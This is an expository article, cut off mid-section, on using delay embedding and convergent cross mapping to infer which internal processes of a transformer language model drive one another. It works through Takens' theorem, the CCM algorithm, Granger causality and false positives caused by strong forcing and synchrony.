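# Using delay embedding and cross mapping to detect which processes inside a language model drive one another

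## Token generation, activation series and what it means for one process to drive another

Delay embedding and cross mapping are methods for inferring, from recordings alone, which parts of a changing system influence which others. Ecologists use them to infer which species or climate variables drive the rest. A large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, is also a changing system. It produces text one piece at a time, and thousands of quantities inside it change as it does. The same methods might also identify which of these internal processes drive which others, but no published study appears to have run cross mapping on a language model's internal activity across tokens. Judging whether they can therefore requires combining mathematical proofs about the methods, results from other systems, and measurements of language models made with related tools. The answer also depends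 on how a language model passes information from one moment to the next, through routes that are unusually restricted and, unlike those in a fishery or a brain, completely known.

### How a model produces text

Nearly all current language models are decoder-only transformers. Such a model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, writes the loop as

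$$y_{n+1} \sim \mathrm{softmax}\big(z(s_n)/T\big), \qquad s_{n+1} = (s_n, y_{n+1})$$

Here $s_n$ is the context (the prompt and everything written so far), and $z$ is a list of scores, one per vocabulary token. The softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The temperature $T$ sets how often the program picks a token other than the most likely one. In the limit $T \to 0$, it always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. Each generation step produces one token and serves as the unit of time.

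Inside a step, the newest token enters as a vector of numbers, and a stack of layers revises that vector from bottom to top. Each layer adds its contribution to the vector and leaves the rest in place, so the vector works as a shared channel through the whole stack. This channel is the residual stream. In the notation of Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, a layer that receives the stream $h_l$ computes

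$$a_l = \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l)), \quad \hat h_l = h_l + a_l, \quad m_l = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Norm}(\hat h_l)), \quad h_{l+1} = \hat h_l + m_l$$

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each token separately, and only attention moves information between tokens. Each of a layer's many attention heads forms a "query" from the current token, compares it with a "key" for every token up to and including that one, and averages the tokens' "values", weighted by how well each key matches the query. The model computes each layer's keys and values from the stream entering that layer and stores them so that later steps don't have to recompute them.

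Given the tokens so far, then, arithmetic fixes every internal value. Chance enters only when the program picks a token.

In dynamical-systems theory, the state of a system is whatever one must know now to work out what can happen next. As Farid points out, the state of a generating model is the whole context, which grows at every step, so the model never returns to an earlier state. Greedy decoding makes the generation loop deterministic, meaning that the present state fixes the next one. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses only greedy decoding. Ordinary sampling makes the loop stochastic, so the present state fixes only the probabilities of the possible next states. An attractor is a set of states that nearby trajectories approach, as a pendulum with friction approaches rest. When a model gets stuck repeating a phrase, one can speak of an attractor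 only with respect to the last stretch of text, because the full context keeps growing.

### Activation series

Cross mapping works on series of single numbers, but a model's internal vectors have thousands of entries. A researcher therefore reads one number from inside the model at each generation step, using one of several methods. The resulting sequence is called an activation series.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite the model's internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is called a feature, and many features match a recognisable concept. A feature's activations at successive tokens, each zero or positive, form a series. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) uses dictionaries of 16,384 features with about 20 active per token, so an average feature is non-zero at roughly one token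 in 800, and its series over a typical answer is mostly zeros.

An attention head outputs a vector, and the vector's length (the square root of the summed squares of its entries) gives a denser series. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, had models write 100-token answers, recorded this length for every head at every token, and analysed all pairs of heads. The length doesn't capture direction, so two quite different outputs can have the same length.

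A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal vectors. A linear probe's reading at token $s$ is $\theta^\top a_s$, the dot product of a learned weight vector $\theta$ and the model's internal vector $a_s$. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), the vectors come from layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) applies linear probes to each token of long answers, so that the score rises where the model names something that does not exist.

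### Where influence can travel

For example, suppose a model with two layers processes a text of three tokens. Heads A and C are in layer 1, and head B is in layer 2. At step 1, the model processes token 1 in layer 1 and then layer 2, and the program picks token 2. The model processes token 2 the same way at step 2 and token 3 at step 3. The possible routes of influence between heads differ between replay, in which a researcher feeds the model a fixed text, and free generation, in which each token picked becomes the model's next input.

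| From | To | Replay | Free generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, step 1 | B, step 1 | Yes, up the residual stream | Yes, same route |
| A, step 1 | B, step 3 | Yes, through the keys and values that layer 2 stored for token 1 | Yes, same route and also through tokens 2 and 3 |
| A, step 1 | C, step 1 | No | No |
| A, step 1 | C, step 2 | No | Only through token 2 |
| B, step 1 | A, step 2 | No | Only through token 2 |
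| A, step 1 | A, step 2 | No | Only through token 2 |

A and C cannot influence each other within a step because both read the stream that enters layer 1, and the model adds their outputs to it afterwards. On replay they cannot influence each other at later steps either, because layer 1 at step 2 computes its keys and values from the streams entering layer 1, which contain nothing that layer 1 has produced.

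On replay, a series A read from one place in a standard transformer has no influence on its own later values, because a layer's output passes only to higher layers, never back into the same layer at the next token. This differs from a fish population, where this year's sardines produce next year's. Any continuity in the series comes from the text and from the layers below.

Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, describe the same two channels in general form. Attention carries information from a layer at one token to a higher layer at the same or a later token. Information can reach a lower layer only through the chosen token, which carries at most $\log_2 |\mathcal{V}|$ bits, where $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the vocabulary size. For a vocabulary of 100,000, the limit is about 17 bits.

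The downward channel is also abrupt. Suppose a change in head B lowers the probability of the most likely next token from 0.60 to 0.55, but the token stays in first place. Under greedy decoding, the program emits the same token, so layer 1 is unchanged at the next step. Under sampling at temperature 1, about five in every hundred runs switch from that token to another, and in those runs everything at the next step can change.

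*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) bases part of its case for monitoring a model's written reasoning on this restriction, since any long enough chain of serial computation has to pass through the text. The restriction is a property of the standard design, and designers have tried to remove it at least since *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (2020). *Attention Latent Feedback* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists about ten architectures that send internal vectors from one token to the next. In the architecture it proposes, every attention and MLP sublayer takes in the previous token's outputs from the same depth and above. For such a model, the last two rows of the table would read "yes" even on replay.

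### What "drives" can mean

"Head A drives head B" can mean that a wired path runs from A to B, that A's past helps predict B, or that changing A would change B. Neuroscientists have separate names for these. *Brain connectivity* (Sporns, 2007) distinguishes anatomical connectivity (physical links), functional connectivity (statistical dependence) and effective connectivity (causal interaction).

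A brain's wiring is hard to map. Until recently, the roundworm *C. elegans* was the only adult organism whose complete wiring biologists knew, according to *Comparison of derivative-based and correlation-based methods to estimate effective connectivity*. A transformer's wiring is known from its architecture, but every head adds to the same residual stream that all heads in higher layers draw on, so a path runs from each head to every head in the layers above. The wiring can rule out some links, but it doesn't show which of the remaining ones the model uses.

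How well one process predicts another can overstate or understate its causal effect. *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (Lizier and Prokopenko, 2008) compares prediction with causal effect in a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1 and update from their own value and those of their two neighbours. It measures prediction with transfer entropy, the number of bits that a neighbour's present value adds to a forecast of a cell's next value when the cell's own past is already known. It measures causal effect with information flow, which scores how the cell's next value would depend on the neighbour's value if someone set that value by hand. Under the update rule studied, transfer entropy from a cell to the one on its right averaged 0.080 bits, while information flow averaged 0.523 bits. Much of the gap came from regions where the cells repeat a regular pattern.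 A cell's own past predicts its future almost perfectly there, so the neighbour adds almost nothing to the forecast, even though changing the neighbour would change the cell.

The opposite error can occur with language models. Luo and colleagues took ordinary sparse-autoencoder features at one layer of two small models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, and ran the models over fixed documents. They tested whether a feature's activation some tokens back helps to reconstruct the model's internal vector at the current token. It did, though less so at greater distances, and the gain vanished when the past activations came from shuffled documents. But because the text was fixed and both the activation and the vector came from the same layer, the model's architecture gave the earlier one no way to influence the later one. The past activation predicts the present vector because both depend on the same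 earlier text. The result supports what Luo and colleagues say about persistence, but it would be a mistake to conclude from it that a feature drives its own future activations.

Interpretability, the study of how a network's internals produce its behaviour, needs the interventional sense of "drive", in which altering one process, the driver, would alter another, the response. Calling a head responsible for a behaviour implies that the behaviour would differ if the head did. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make this case in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, using the example of refusal. If activations at some layer accurately predict whether a model will refuse a request, then refusal can be decoded from that layer, but the layer does not necessarily cause it, since an earlier layer may encode some other concept that affects both.

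Collecting more observations does not by itself settle what an intervention would do. According to *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026), Bareinboim and colleagues proved in 2022 that for almost all causal models of a standard kind, observations do not fully determine the effects of interventions. A method that only observes a system must therefore also rely on assumptions about it, and cross mapping assumes a good deal about how the system's state changes over time.

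### Why use recordings when one can intervene

Anyone with a model's weights can set an internal value by hand and see what changes, but the number of candidate pairs is one reason to study passive recordings as well. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads and about a million ordered pairs. On replay, the wiring rules out roughly half of these, leaving 507,904. Two of the 16,384-feature dictionaries at different layers give 268 million pairs. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries of up to 30 million features on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They compute links between features from the weights. Only about a hundred features are active at each token, but the resulting graphs can reach millions of links even for short prompts.

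Interventions are also laborious. Joshi and colleagues note that altering neurons and measuring the effect on behaviour requires many experiments and people to label the outputs.

Recording has less of an advantage over intervention than these arguments suggest. Altering one head in a single run shows its effect on every head it might drive, so testing all 1,024 heads takes 1,024 altered runs per text, not a million. Recording takes only one run, but the analyst must then carry out about half a million statistical tests. At the usual threshold of one false alarm in twenty, these would produce about 25,000 spurious links if all the pairs were unrelated. It makes more sense to use recordings to draw up a shortlist and interventions to check it.

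The case for using recordings is stronger when influence builds up over a long answer. The graphs of Ameisen and colleagues each explain one output token on one prompt. They also hold attention patterns fixed, so they leave out any influence a feature has by changing where heads attend. A recorded series can span hundreds of generation steps and would, in principle, reflect influence by any route.

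Intervention is also sometimes impossible, as Lizier and Prokopenko observe of complex systems generally. For language models, this is true in only a narrow set of cases. An analyst who has both the text and the weights can replay the text and intervene at will. But an outside auditor may have only logged activations from a model whose weights the developer has withdrawn or never shared, and so cannot run the model to intervene on it.

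## How delay embedding and cross mapping work

Cross mapping relies on the fact that, in a deterministic system, a short series of values of one measured quantity can represent the state of the whole system. For example, one photograph of a pendulum shows its angle but not which way it is swinging. Two photographs taken a moment apart show its angle and velocity, which together make up its whole state. Delay embedding uses successive values in the same way to represent the state of a system with many variables when a researcher has recorded only one of them.

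### Rebuilding a state from one series

Suppose a system's state $x_t$ follows a fixed rule $x_{t+1} = F(x_t)$ and has settled onto an attractor $A$. The researcher cannot see the state, only one number $a_t = f(x_t)$ at each time step. From that series the researcher builds delay vectors,

$$\mathbf{a}_t = \big(a_t,\; a_{t-\tau},\; \dots,\; a_{t-(E-1)\tau}\big)$$

Each delay vector combines the current value with $E-1$ earlier values, spaced $\tau$ steps apart, into a point in $E$ dimensions. The set of all these points is the shadow manifold. In 1981 Floris Takens proved that it is, in general, a faithful copy of the attractor, though it may be bent and stretched. Butler, Feng and Djurić give a version of the theorem in *On Causal Discovery with Convergent Cross Mapping* that requires $E > 2\dim(A)$. For almost every $F$ and $f$, the map from $x_t$ to $\mathbf{a}_t$ is then an embedding,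 meaning that it is smooth and one-to-one and has a smooth inverse. Each delay vector therefore corresponds to exactly one state, and nearby delay vectors correspond to nearby states.

The factor of two comes from the need to avoid crossings, where a single point on the shadow manifold would represent two states with different futures. If a loop of string lies on a table in a figure eight, nudging it along the table only moves the crossing, but in three dimensions the slightest nudge can separate the two strands. In general, a small nudge can separate two pieces of dimension $d$ when the space around them has more than $2d$ dimensions. *Generalized Theorems for Nonlinear State Space Reconstruction* (Deyle and Sugihara, 2011) uses such nudges in two of its proofs.

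The theorem has several conditions:

- **Determinism without outside influence.** Besides being deterministic, both the dynamics and the observation must be free of outside influence, as *NIPS* (2025), a paper on inferring networks from partial measurements, points out. A fish population under changing weather meets this condition only if the weather counts as part of the system. Deyle and Sugihara cite later theorems by Jaroslav Stark and colleagues that cover forced systems and some stochastic ones.
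- **Smoothness.** Small changes in the state must have small effects on the next state and on the measurement. Takens also assumed that the rule could run backwards, so that no two states have the same successor.
- **Finite dimension.** The attractor's dimension must be finite, and in practice low enough for the researcher to collect more than twice that many values per delay vector.
- **A generic observation.** The measured number must not hide part of the state through some special symmetry. It need not be one of the system's basic variables. A series can also blend several of them, as R-universe's *Empirical Dynamic Modeling*, a software tutorial, explains.

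The standard example of a bad observation is the Z coordinate of the Lorenz system, a set of three equations from 1963 whose attractor has two lobes. Lags of the X coordinate reproduce both lobes, but lags of Z stack one lobe on top of the other because the system is symmetric with respect to Z. Adding 0.01 X to Z restores a valid copy. Such cases are exceptional, but how exceptional depends on the version of the theorem. Takens proved his result for "generic" systems and observations, and Deyle and Sugihara point out that the exceptions to a generic property can still have non-zero probability. Sauer, Yorke and Casdagli later proved the stronger statement that almost every choice works.

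Deyle and Sugihara also extended the theorem to several series at once. The coordinates of a delay vector can be lags of different series, or simultaneous values of many series with no lags at all, as long as there are enough of them. *Causal‐Guided Ultra‐Long‐Term Time Series Forecasting Via Anticipated Covariates* (2026) states that $m$ values from each of $k$ series are enough if $k \cdot m > 2\dim(A)$. For an attractor of dimension 5, a researcher could use eleven lags of one series or six lags of each of two. This matters for language models because one answer may last only a few hundred generation steps, while thousands of activation series run in parallel.

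Delay vectors that mix several series are less useful for finding drivers, because when one predicts something, the researcher cannot tell which series carried the information. Searching through combinations of series for the best predictor has a similar weakness, because the search can select a series that is merely correlated. Cross mapping therefore normally builds each shadow manifold from one series.

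### Recovering a driver from its response

Sugihara, May and colleagues (2012), in *Detecting Causality in Complex Ecosystems*, introduced convergent cross mapping (CCM) and illustrated it with two simulated species whose populations affect each other:

$$X(t+1) = X(t)\,[3.8 - 3.8X(t) - 0.02\,Y(t)]$$
$$Y(t+1) = Y(t)\,[3.5 - 3.5Y(t) - 0.1\,X(t)]$$

Population X affects population Y with strength 0.1, and Y affects X with strength 0.02. An ordinary correlation does not detect this relationship, because the two populations rise and fall together for a while, then move in opposite directions, then show no pattern. Over 1,000 steps, Sugihara and colleagues found a correlation of 0.0054.

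Y's own record nevertheless contains X. Write $r$ for Y's growth rate, 3.5, and $b$ for the strength of X's effect, 0.1. Solving the second equation for X gives

$$X(t) = \frac{r - rY(t) - Y(t+1)/Y(t)}{b}$$

Suppose $Y(t) = 0.5$ and $X(t) = 0.6$. Then $Y(t+1) = 0.5 \times (3.5 - 1.75 - 0.06) = 0.845$. Someone who knows only the two values of Y can work backwards to find $X(t)$, since $0.845/0.5 = 1.69$ and $(3.5 - 1.75 - 1.69)/0.1 = 0.6$. This is possible because species X changes Y's growth from what it would have been with Y alone.

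This recovery is sensitive to measurement error, however. Misreading $Y(t+1)$ as 0.855 instead of 0.845 lowers the recovered X from 0.6 to 0.4, because the formula divides by $b\,Y(t) = 0.05$ and so multiplies errors by twenty. Recovering Y from X is even more sensitive because it means dividing by $0.02\,X(t)$. At $X(t) = 0.6$, an error of 0.01 in $X(t+1)$ shifts the recovered Y by 0.83, when Y can only lie between 0 and 1. Weak influence can be recovered in principle, but doing so requires much cleaner data.

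If Y has no effect on X, the 0.02 becomes zero and the formula for Y would require dividing by zero. X's record then contains no information about Y. So to test whether X drives Y, the researcher tries to estimate X from Y. Sugihara and colleagues give the example that if the weather drives a fish population, a record of the fish can be used to estimate the weather, but a record of the weather cannot be used to estimate the state of the fish.

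Butler and colleagues give the general argument. Suppose a system $x$ drives a system $y$, and nothing drives $x$. The past and future of $y$ both depend on $x$, so the self-contained system that includes $y$ is the pair $(x, y)$. By Takens' theorem, delay vectors of a measurement on $y$ reconstruct the state of that pair. Dropping the $y$ part leaves the state of $x$, so there is a smooth map from the response's shadow manifold to the driver's. But delay vectors of a measurement on $x$ reconstruct only $x$. One driver state can occur with many different response states, so no function gives the response from the driver's history, unless the response is so strongly forced that it has no independent behaviour left. The next section covers that case.

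The logistic equations do not strictly meet Takens' conditions, because two different populations can have the same successor, so the rule cannot be run backwards. The algebra shows that recovery still works, and that it needs only two values of Y, although the theorem requires five for a two-dimensional attractor. Meeting the bound on $E$ guarantees recovery, but fewer lags are often enough.

### Why Granger causality can miss the same link

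The older approach asks whether the driver's record improves a forecast of the response. The economist Clive Granger proposed this test in 1969. Let $U$ be all the variables that might matter. X "Granger-causes" Y if forecasts of Y get worse when X's past is no longer available:

$$\sigma^2\big(Y \mid \overline{U}\big) < \sigma^2\big(Y \mid \overline{U - X}\big)$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the forecast error, and the bar means the forecast uses only past values. Transfer entropy is based on the same idea.

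Granger's test requires what Sugihara and colleagues call separability, meaning that information about the cause exists only in the cause's own record and is lost when that record is deleted. Linear systems with random inputs meet this requirement. The two species do not, because Y's past already contains information about X. One step after the example above, $Y(t-1) = 0.5$ and $Y(t) = 0.845$, which give $X(t-1) = 0.6$. The first equation then gives $X(t) = 0.6 \times (3.8 - 2.28 - 0.01) = 0.906$, and the second gives $Y(t+1) \approx 0.382$. A perfect forecaster can therefore predict Y from two of its past values, and adding X's record does not improve the prediction. By Granger's definition, X does not cause Y, even though X appears in Y's equation.

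Real forecasters are far from perfect. Sugihara and colleagues also ran Granger tests on data from these equations. The most common Granger test fits a linear model that predicts each series from past values of both. With 300 time steps, it found the influence of X on Y but missed the weaker influence of Y on X. A frequency-based test gave the same result. With 3,000 steps, both tests found both links, but the linear model needed 23 lags and 49 coefficients to do so, although the system's next state depends only on the previous step.

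So the tests did better than the separability argument alone would suggest. A linear model cannot do the nonlinear algebra that recovers X from Y, so X's record can still improve the forecast. Measurement error has a similar effect. If Y's record gives X only to within 0.2, a direct reading of X is still useful. Separability fails completely only for an ideal forecaster with exact data. With short or noisy data, the result of a Granger test on such a system depends on the forecasting model and the length of the series, which makes a negative result hard to interpret.

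### The algorithm

Real systems rarely come with equations to solve. CCM replaces the algebra with a search for similar moments in the past. To test whether X drives Y, one proceeds as follows:

1. Build delay vectors $\mathbf{y}(t) = (Y(t), Y(t-\tau), \dots, Y(t-(E-1)\tau))$ from the suspected response.
2. For a given time $t$, find the $E+1$ delay vectors closest to $\mathbf{y}(t)$ in ordinary straight-line distance. Leave out $\mathbf{y}(t)$ itself and every vector that shares a value with it. $E+1$ is the smallest number of points that can surround a point in $E$ dimensions, as three corners surround a point in a plane.
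3. Call the neighbours' times $t_1, \dots, t_{E+1}$ and their distances $d_1, \dots, d_{E+1}$, from nearest to farthest. Give each neighbour the weight
$$w_i = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}, \qquad u_i = e^{-d_i/d_1}$$
4. Look up X at those same times, and take the weighted mean as the estimate: $\hat X(t) = \sum_i w_i X(t_i)$.
5. Do this for many values of $t$ and compute the correlation between the estimates and the true values of X. This correlation is the cross-map skill.
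6. Repeat with more and more delay vectors available as neighbours, and see whether the skill rises. Their number is the library length, $L$.

For example, when $E = 2$, each estimate uses three neighbours. If their distances are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, then $u_1 = e^{-1} \approx 0.368$, $u_2 = e^{-2} \approx 0.135$ and $u_3 = e^{-3} \approx 0.050$. Dividing by their sum, 0.553, gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If X was 0.60, 0.70 and 0.40 at the three times, the estimate is about 0.61.

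The weights depend only on the ratios between distances. Neighbours at distances 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 would get the same weights as neighbours at 1, 2 and 3, so closer neighbours improve the estimate only if X's values at those times are closer to the value being estimated. The formula fails when the nearest neighbour is at distance zero. This is rare with fish counts, but it would happen often with a sparse-autoencoder feature, whose many zeros produce identical delay vectors. An analyst would have to choose a denser series or change the weighting.

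### Why the skill has to rise

A single value of cross-map skill shows little, because two series can be correlated for many reasons. Sugihara and colleagues look for convergence, a rise in skill towards a plateau as the library grows. More data fill in the response's shadow manifold and bring neighbours closer together, so the estimates improve if a smooth map from the manifold to the driver exists. Without noise, the skill would approach 1, but noise and limited data keep it lower.

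When X drives Y but Y has no effect on X, X's delay vectors may still predict Y to some extent, since Y partly depends on X. But this skill stays flat as the library grows, because extra data cannot supply the missing information about Y's own state.

Sugihara and colleagues tested cross mapping on two Hénon maps (simple two-variable chaotic systems), one of which drove the other. With 4,000 points and $E = 3$, they recovered the driver from the response with a skill of 0.808. In the other direction, the skill was −0.113. They compared the result with 1,000 surrogate series that kept the original's power spectrum (how much of its variation occurs at each frequency) but removed the link, and fewer than 1% of these did as well. An earlier method by Schiff and colleagues had missed the link at the same settings.

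Researchers who don't check for convergence can get the direction of influence wrong. Le Van Quyen and colleagues tested their method on a chaotic Rössler system that drives a Lorenz system. They found that the driver predicted the response better than the response predicted the driver, and correctly concluded that the Rössler system was the driver. Sugihara and colleagues reanalyzed this case and found that, with enough data, the response predicts the driver better. In short series, either direction can predict better, depending on where the series starts. Le Van Quyen and colleagues reached the right conclusion because they had the ranking backwards and also interpreted it backwards.

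How quickly the skill rises also roughly indicates the strength of the effect. For the two species above, estimates of X from Y converge faster than estimates of Y from X, which is consistent with the fivefold difference between the effects. Sugihara and colleagues show that the variance of an estimate is roughly proportional to one over the square of the coupling strength, so at equal library length the weaker link's estimates have about 25 times the variance. The comparison holds only if other factors, such as the noise in the two series, are equal.

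Finding close neighbours takes more data when the attractor has more dimensions. With $L$ data points on a $d$-dimensional attractor, the typical distance between neighbours shrinks roughly as $L^{-1/d}$. Halving that distance takes four times as much data when $d = 2$, and about a thousand times as much when $d = 10$. A few hundred points may be plenty for two fish species but far too few for a system that can move in twenty independent directions.

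### Choosing the number of lags and their spacing

In theory $E$ should exceed twice the attractor's dimension, but the researcher seldom knows that dimension. Sugihara and colleagues use the delay vectors of a series to predict its future on data held out from the library, and keep the $E$ that predicts best. If $E$ is too small, the shadow manifold crosses itself and states with different futures look alike, which makes the forecast worse. Butler and colleagues use the method of false nearest neighbours, which adds lags one at a time and checks whether points that were close move far apart with each new lag. Once few of them do, $E$ is large enough. An $E$ much larger than necessary spreads the points out and leaves few close neighbours.

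Any spacing $\tau$ would work in theory, given enough dimensions and no noise. Butler and colleagues use the Lorenz system to show how the choice matters in practice. At $\tau = 1$, successive values are almost equal, and the shadow manifold collapses towards a line. At $\tau = 10$, the two lobes are clear. At $\tau = 40$, the reconstruction is still valid but so folded that it is harder to use. They choose the first lag at which the series' correlation with its own past falls below 0.5. Some researchers instead use the first lag at which it reaches zero, which gives a larger $\tau$ and leaves fewer delay vectors. With 300 time steps, $E = 5$ and $\tau = 10$, the first 40 steps have too few earlier values to form a full delay vector, leaving 260.

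Slow trends can distort the delay this rule gives. When Butler and colleagues added a steady upward drift to a chaotic series, the rule gave $\tau = 33$, compared with $\tau = 1$ for a companion series without drift. They recommend removing trends first.

They also propose two checks on whether a series suits cross mapping. One measures whether the series predicts its own future better than surrogate series with the same power spectrum do. If it doesn't, it probably comes from a random process with no attractor to rebuild. The other measures recurrence, the fraction of delay vectors that have a close neighbour from a well-separated time. Without such neighbours, the algorithm matches each moment to the moments just before and after it, and two smooth series will seem to predict each other because both change slowly.

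Butler and colleagues demonstrated the effect by simulating two unrelated sine waves of different frequencies. Anyone who stopped after the first 200 samples would have inferred a link, because the cross-mapping skill fell only later, shortly after the waves began to revisit earlier positions. In another test, they paired a Lorenz variable with a surrogate series made from a different Lorenz variable. Over 500 steps, CCM falsely indicated a causal connection between the two. A careful analyst would have doubted this result, because only 57% of the surrogate's delay vectors had a recurrent neighbour.

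### What a recovered driver proves

Sugihara and colleagues call convergence a necessary condition for causation, meaning that if X drives Y, it must be possible to estimate X from Y's record. They also claim the converse, that such an estimate succeeds "only if X is causally influencing Y". Takens' theorem, within its conditions, supports only the first claim. According to *Tangent Space Causal Inference* (2024), the method's key assumption is that a cross map exists only between dynamically coupled systems.

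The assumption can fail, as it does for two clocks that keep perfect time in separate rooms. Anyone who reads one can tell what the other shows, yet stopping one would leave the other running. Butler and colleagues regard such exactly matched periods as too special to be a general concern. Synchrony and shared drivers are more common sources of the same error, and Sugihara and colleagues say that a researcher must rule out synchrony before concluding that influence runs both ways.

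A failure to recover X is not decisive either, because real data may not meet the theorem's conditions. Butler and colleagues simulated two noisy linear series, one driving the other, and CCM found no link in either direction over 500 steps. Takens' theorem does not cover such series because they have no attractor. Butler and colleagues recommend Granger causality for series that a linear model describes well.

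Cross mapping can recover only limited information about a system, even with perfect data and a system that meets every condition. Cummins, Gedeon and Spendlove (2015), in *On the Efficacy of State Space Reconstruction Methods in Determining Causality*, represent a system as an interaction graph, with an arrow from $x$ to $y$ whenever $x$ appears in the equation for $y$'s rate of change. They prove that in a purely deterministic system, reconstruction from time series can recover at best the graph's transitive closure, which adds an arrow from one variable to another wherever a chain of arrows already leads from the first to the second.

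Suppose A drives B and B drives C. C's record then contains information about B and, through B, about A, so the method detects that A drives C. It would give the same result if A also acted on C directly, and no amount of data would distinguish the two cases. If variables form a loop, such as A driving B, B driving C and C driving A, the method detects influence in both directions between every pair, so it can't identify the direct links within the loop. It can still identify which groups of mutually connected variables drive which other groups.

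Sugihara and colleagues knew that driving passes along chains in this way, and saw it as a basis for extending the method to larger networks. In their most complex simulation, CCM recovered every link among five species. Three of the species affect one another, and each also affects the remaining two. In that network, any species that affects another through a chain also affects it directly, so the simulation could not show whether CCM can distinguish direct links from indirect ones.

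Cummins and colleagues also recommend a different test from CCM, an algorithm by Pecora and colleagues that checks directly whether the map between two shadow manifolds is continuous. They argue that this is closer to what the theory establishes. CCM measures how accurate the estimates are, and a weak link can give poor estimates even when the map is continuous, as the twentyfold magnification of errors in the two-species example shows. The continuity test has the same limit on indirect links as CCM, because that limit comes from the reconstruction.

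On replay, an inferred link from head A to a higher head B means at best that A affects B, possibly through many heads in between. In free generation, influence can also return to lower layers through the chosen token. If all 1,024 heads of the model in the earlier example can affect that choice, they form one loop, and a perfect reconstruction would show every head driving every other, a total of 1,047,552 links. To learn anything from free generation, an analyst would have to compare how strong the links are or how quickly they act, and Takens' theorem doesn't rank links by either.

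## Why strong forcing, synchrony and shared drivers give false positives

Cross mapping can find the direction of one-way driving only because the driver's record lacks the part of the response's state that comes from the response's own past. When that part is very small, the driver's record almost completely determines the response, so each series can be estimated from the other even though the influence runs only one way.

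In the supplement to their 2012 paper, Sugihara and colleagues warn that under "pathologically strong forcing" the response becomes "enslaved", meaning that its next state no longer depends noticeably on its present one. The response is then effectively another measurement of the driver, so Takens' theorem applies to both records and each can be used to recover the other. Sugihara and colleagues concede that this case is hard to tell apart from real two-way influence.

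They show the effect with their two-species model, after setting Y's influence on X to zero. Their figure plots the skill of estimating Y from X against the strength of the forcing (from 0 to 1.5) and the library length (up to 2,000). Since Y does not drive X, a test based on convergence should find nothing. At moderate forcing, the estimates have some skill, but it does not improve with library length. At high forcing, skill rises to a plateau where the estimates do converge, just as they would if Y drove X.

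*Inferring causality from noisy time series data* (2016) uses the same equations with slightly different growth rates. At a forcing of 0.5, estimates of X from Y converged to a skill of 0.96, correctly indicating that X drives Y. Estimates of Y from X also converged, to 0.43, which is a false positive because Y had no effect on X. The two series were not yet synchronised at this forcing, though they did synchronise when it was stronger.

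A skill of 0.43 can converge because a nearest-neighbour estimate approximates the average value of Y for a given stretch of X. A longer library improves this average until the only error left is the variation in Y that X can't account for. Partial dependence can therefore make skill rise and level off well below 1. Noise also lowers the plateau for real links, so a plateau below 1 is grounds for dismissing a link only in perfect data.

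### How long the response's own past lasts

The simplest case needs no chaos. Let $x$ be any series that $y$ doesn't affect, and let

$$y(t+1) = a\,y(t) + b\,x(t), \qquad 0 < a < 1$$

Replacing $y(t-1)$, $y(t-2)$ and so on by their own formulas gives

$$y(t) = b\big[x(t-1) + a\,x(t-2) + \dots + a^{E-2}x(t-E+1)\big] + a^{E-1}\,y(t-E+1)$$

Every $x$ in the brackets belongs to the driver's delay vector of $E$ values, so that vector fixes $y(t)$ except for the last term, the remainder of the response's own past. With $E = 6$, the factor in front of that term is $0.5^5$, or about 3%, when $a = 0.5$, and $0.9^5$, or 59%, when $a = 0.9$. Reducing it to 3% when $a = 0.9$ would take 34 values.

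If $x$ is random, with no correlation between steps, the best possible correlation between $y$ and an estimate from $x$'s delay vector is $\sqrt{1 - a^{2(E-1)}}$. This is above 0.999 for $a = 0.5$ and about 0.81 for $a = 0.9$. In the other direction, two consecutive values of $y$ determine $x$ exactly, since $x(t-1) = (y(t) - a\,y(t-1))/b$. Both directions can therefore show high skill, even though only $x$ drives $y$.

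The coupling strength $b$ doesn't appear in the leftover factor. Once the starting value has died away, doubling $b$ doubles $y$ and leaves the proportions unchanged. A weak driver can therefore produce this false positive as easily as a strong one, provided the response's own past fades quickly. In the extreme case, $a = 0$, the response has no memory (like an activation series on replay), and $y(t)$ is $b\,x(t-1)$.

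Strong forcing is one way to shorten a driven process's memory of its own past. In the two-species model, when Y has a growth rate of 3.7 and no forcing, it is chaotic and small differences in its state grow. Suppose X then forces Y with strength 1.5, and X is held at 0.65 to keep the arithmetic simple. Y's growth rate falls to $3.7 - 1.5 \times 0.65 = 2.725$, Y settles near 0.47, and a small difference in its state shrinks by about 27% at each step. After five steps, about a fifth of the difference is left. A real X would vary, but the forcing would still suppress the chaos that kept Y's own history relevant.

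### Generalised synchrony

Physicists had studied this situation well before ecologists took up cross mapping. Rulkov, Sushchik and colleagues (1995), in *Generalized synchronization of chaos in directionally coupled chaotic systems*, considered a driver $x$ that acts on a response $y$ without feedback, and asked when the response's state becomes a function of the driver's:

$$y(t) = \phi(x(t))$$

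This is generalised synchrony. Each driver state goes with only one response state, so the pair can no longer take every combination of the two. The two systems need not look alike. Identical synchrony, in which $y$ equals $x$, is the special case where $\phi$ is the identity map.

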